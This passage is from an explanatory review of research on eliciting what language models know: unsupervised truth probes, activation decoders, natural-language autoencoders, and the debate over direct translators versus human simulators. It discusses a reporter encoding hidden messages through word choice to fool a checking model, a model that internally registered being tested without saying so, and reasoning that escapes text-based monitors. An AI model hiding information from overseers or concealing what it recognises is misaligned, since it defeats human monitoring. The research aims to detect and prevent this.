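| Bootstrapped prompting | The model labels some examples, then labels more with those in its prompt, over several rounds |
| Contrast-Consistent Search | A probe looks for a direction along which a claim followed by "True" and the same claim followed by "False" take opposite values |
| Principal component | A probe uses the direction along which the difference between those two activations varies most |
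| Easy-to-hard probe | A probe learns from labelled comparisons of numbers, and the researchers apply it unchanged to the harder task |

Farquhar and colleagues showed that Contrast-Consistent Search can detect a character's opinion instead of the truth. Canavan and colleagues then asked whether this also happens with other methods and more realistic data.

The researchers began with school-level mathematics problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. In one version, the prompt added that a professor had given a certain answer, chosen at random from the two solutions. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy when the researchers instead added exclamation marks and other punctuation to one solution, and within 2 points when they changed the tense of one solution. Cluster-norm, a correction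 designed for this problem, made no appreciable difference in the professor version.

Part of the fall might be reasonable, because a professor's opinion is evidence and no single prompt showed that this professor was right only half the time.

The results on LIAR, a collection of statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact, are harder to excuse. Each statement has one label for accuracy and another for political leaning, and the two are uncorrelated. When the prompt was about whether a statement was left-wing, every method's verdicts agreed more with the political labels, as they should. When it was about whether the statement was factually correct, nearly every method's verdicts still agreed more with the political labels. An 8-billion-parameter model may lack the information needed to assess many of these statements, which would explain low accuracy on factual correctness but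 not the closer agreement with the political labels.

### Unbalanced data and questions without an answer

Researchers without labels also don't know how many of their examples are true. This matters for Contrast-Consistent Search and the principal-component method, because both subtract the average activation for each added word, "True" or "False", to remove the word's effect.

A toy example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the first number in an activation encodes the added word and the second encodes whether the whole text is true. A correct claim followed by "True" has the activation (1, 1), and an incorrect claim followed by "True" has (1, −1). If the set contains equal numbers of each, the average is (1, 0), and subtracting it removes the word but keeps the truth signal, leaving (0, 1) and (0, −1). If every claim in the set is correct, the average is (1, 1), and subtracting it removes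 both, leaving (0, 0).

As the toy account predicts, both probes did much worse when Canavan and colleagues trained them only on correct solutions to the mathematics problems. But when trained only on incorrect solutions, the probes did about as well as with a balanced set, or better, although the toy account predicts an equally large drop. This result surprised the researchers, and it means that the toy account leaves out something important about how the model represents errors.

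The third condition was a set that mixed the mathematics with political claims that have no factual answer, such as a claim that the law should treat the right to bear arms as fundamental to personal liberty. A good method would give correct solutions very high scores, incorrect ones very low scores, and political claims scores in between. Canavan and colleagues measured this by

relative confidence = ½ Var(M) ÷ [½ Var(M) + ½ Var(P) + ¼ (mean of M − mean of P)²]

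where M stands for the scores on mathematics, P for the scores on politics, and Var for the variance, a measure of how widely scores spread. If the mathematics scores have a variance of 4, the political ones have a variance of 0.25, and the means are equal, relative confidence is 2 ÷ 2.125, or 94 percent. If both sets of scores have the same distribution, it is 50 percent.

Every method that used easy labels or no labels scored below 60 percent, including some with an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a summary of the work, describes two ways this happened. Some probes had learned only to distinguish mathematics from politics. Bootstrapped prompting ended up marking all the politically liberal answers correct. Each round added more of the model's own verdicts to the prompt, and these were consistent with one another.

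The researchers concede that few real tasks would mix school mathematics with politics, and that the difference between the two made the first failure more likely. A probe trained with correct labels, with a target of 0.5 for political claims, separated the three groups well. So the 70-billion-parameter model's activations contained the distinction, but the other methods failed to find it.

### Whether combining methods helps

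Canavan and colleagues hoped that two changes would help. One was to train a single probe with the consistency loss on the hard task and correct labels on the easy one. The consistency loss, which needs no labels, should find prominent features in the hard examples, and the labels should exclude any that are unrelated to truth.

The other hope was ensembling, which combines the scores of many different probes in case at least one has found the truth. They used 128 or 256 probes at a time. In one version, each probe had the same weight, but a probe that disagreed with the rest on most examples had its scores reversed first. In another, the weight was proportional to

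e^((AUROC on the easy task − 0.5) ÷ 0.1)

so a probe with an AUROC of 0.9 on the easy task counted about 55 times as much as one that was only guessing.

These combinations sometimes helped. Ensembles of principal components were the only methods whose verdicts on LIAR followed accuracy more than politics when the prompt was about accuracy. But on comments from news sites, when the prompt was about sexual explicitness, their verdicts followed toxicity at least as closely. None of the combinations reached a relative confidence of 60 percent on the set that mixed mathematics with politics.

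The tests also gave unsupervised probes an advantage. Like Burns and colleagues, the researchers used the correct labels to choose which end of a probe's direction means "true". On questions nobody can answer, a user would have to guess, and would get no warning if the method failed, since only correct labels can reveal a failure. However, Canavan and colleagues did not test the much larger models now in use, or methods that retrain the whole model, some of which have matched training on correct labels in standard tests.

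### Translating activations into text

A probe answers one question, which its designer chooses beforehand. Newer tools give ordinary-language answers to open questions about activations. *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2026) built one by training a copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct as a decoder. The researchers take activations from layer 15 of the original model, insert them at the start of the decoder's processing, and ask the decoder a question about them.

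A typical training example starts with an instruction to behave like a pirate, followed by the question "What color is the sky?" The decoder often receives only the activations for the sky question, which still carry traces of the instruction. The decoder then has to answer "How will the assistant speak?" with "Like a pirate".

In one test, the model had a hidden instruction to play one of 25 scientists. The decoder identified the scientist 19 percentage points more often than GPT-4, although GPT-4 could read the whole conversation and the decoder had only activations from the user's part. A linear probe would have needed a list of the scientists in advance. In another test, the decoder used the activations for the name of a person or thing to answer questions about it, such as which sport LeBron James plays. It beat linear probes by an average of 32 points.

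The second result is harder to interpret because the decoder is a copy of a model that had already learned about LeBron James. It needs only to detect his name in the activations to answer "basketball", so a correct answer doesn't show that the activations contained the fact that he plays basketball.

The decoder's training labels raise the problem of the two reporters again. Another language model, OpenAI's o1-preview, wrote all 16,732 examples from the text of the prompts and conversations. The researchers know that the pirate label is right because they chose the persona. But nobody can produce labels this way for what a model represents about a claim that neither people nor o1-preview can judge. Two decoders could have the same loss on every training example even if one reports the original model's state and the other reconstructs the text and answers as o1-preview would.

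Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) use no labels in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One copy of a model turns an activation into a description, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction. Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders*, a plainer account of the method, explains that nobody can directly check whether a description is accurate, so the quality of the reconstruction serves as a proxy.

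This closely resembles a family of proposals from the 2022 contest, in which a second model had to guess the predictor's activations from the reporter's answers. The Alignment Research Center's counterexample was a reporter that hides information in its choice of words. A sentence with ten places where either of two phrasings would do can encode 1,024 different messages, regardless of what it means to a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their training does not explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful, but they found that the descriptions became more informative during training. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions also revealed cases in which the model represented that it was being tested but did not mention it, and other methods supported those findings. This is evidence that the descriptions are useful, though it comes from questions that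 other methods could check.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, concludes that it is becoming more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations directly. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 solves problems without written reasoning much better than earlier Claude models did, so people who monitor only its text may miss more of what it is doing. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

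### Whether truth is simpler than human opinion

Optimists reply that a direct translator is easier to learn than a human simulator. The predictor already computes where the diamond is, because it needs this to predict the footage. A direct translator only has to read off the result, whereas a human simulator also has to model how people draw conclusions from footage. Christiano and colleagues themselves found it plausible that direct translation is the most natural way for a reporter to answer. Truth probes trained on sums also work on sentences about cities, which fits this view, since a probe can't learn what people believe about geography from sums.

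But a language model probably already represents what many kinds of people believe, as Farquhar and colleagues argued, so it doesn't have to build a model of human opinion just for the reporter. Reading off "what most people would say" may then be as simple as reading off the truth. The results on LIAR suggest that something other than truth can be easier to find, even when the prompt asks for truth.

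In the earlier example, with 20 predictable mistakes in 1,000 labels, the direct translator's total loss exceeds the human simulator's by about 92 nats, or 133 bits. If training balanced fit against simplicity exactly, it would favor the direct translator only if that translator took over 133 fewer bits to describe. With a million labels and the same share of mistakes, the required difference would be about 133,000 bits. Adding more human labels would therefore make training less likely to favor the direct translator if people kept making the same mistakes. Real training doesn't balance fit and simplicity exactly, so these figures illustrate the trade-off but don't predict anything about a particular model.

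Many optimists also expect a model that is honest to stay honest. Direct translation should be the easiest way to answer while the model is simple, and after each small improvement, staying honest should take less adjustment than becoming a human simulator. The Alignment Research Center objects that a predictor may start predicting some part of the world in an entirely new way. The reporter would have to learn to translate this from scratch, and simulating people might be easier. It could then repeat human opinion about that part of the world while still answering honestly about the rest.

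*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries to get beyond human opinion by training a model on judgements from evaluators of varying quality and labelling each judgement with its evaluator's quality. When the model is used, it receives the label for an ideal evaluator. Similar proposals in the contest met the objection that a model may learn how the evaluators in its training data judge, and then behave unpredictably when asked for a quality that none of them had.

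An experiment could distinguish a direct translator from a human simulator if the researchers knew answers that the people supplying the labels did not. With computer programs, for example, the researchers could train a reporter on engineers' labels, using only programs the engineers can judge correctly. They would then test it on programs that engineers consistently misjudge but that a proof checker or an exhaustive test can settle. On these, a direct translator should have an AUROC near 1 and a human simulator an AUROC near 0, because the simulator would score the faulty programs higher than the correct ones. This test requires the model to represent accurately which programs are faulty. The experiments with implanted facts showed that a model can come to represent a falsehood as true, and then even a perfect translator would give the wrong answer.

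Repeating the test on larger models would show which reporter training favours as models get better at predicting both the world and people. Researchers could also add predictable mistakes to the labels, a few at a time, and see how many it takes before the reporter starts to copy them. If it took many mistakes, and more in larger models, the optimists would have strong evidence, at least for programs. Applying the result to history or medicine would require assuming that it carries over, and probes for correct answers have often failed to transfer between distant subjects.
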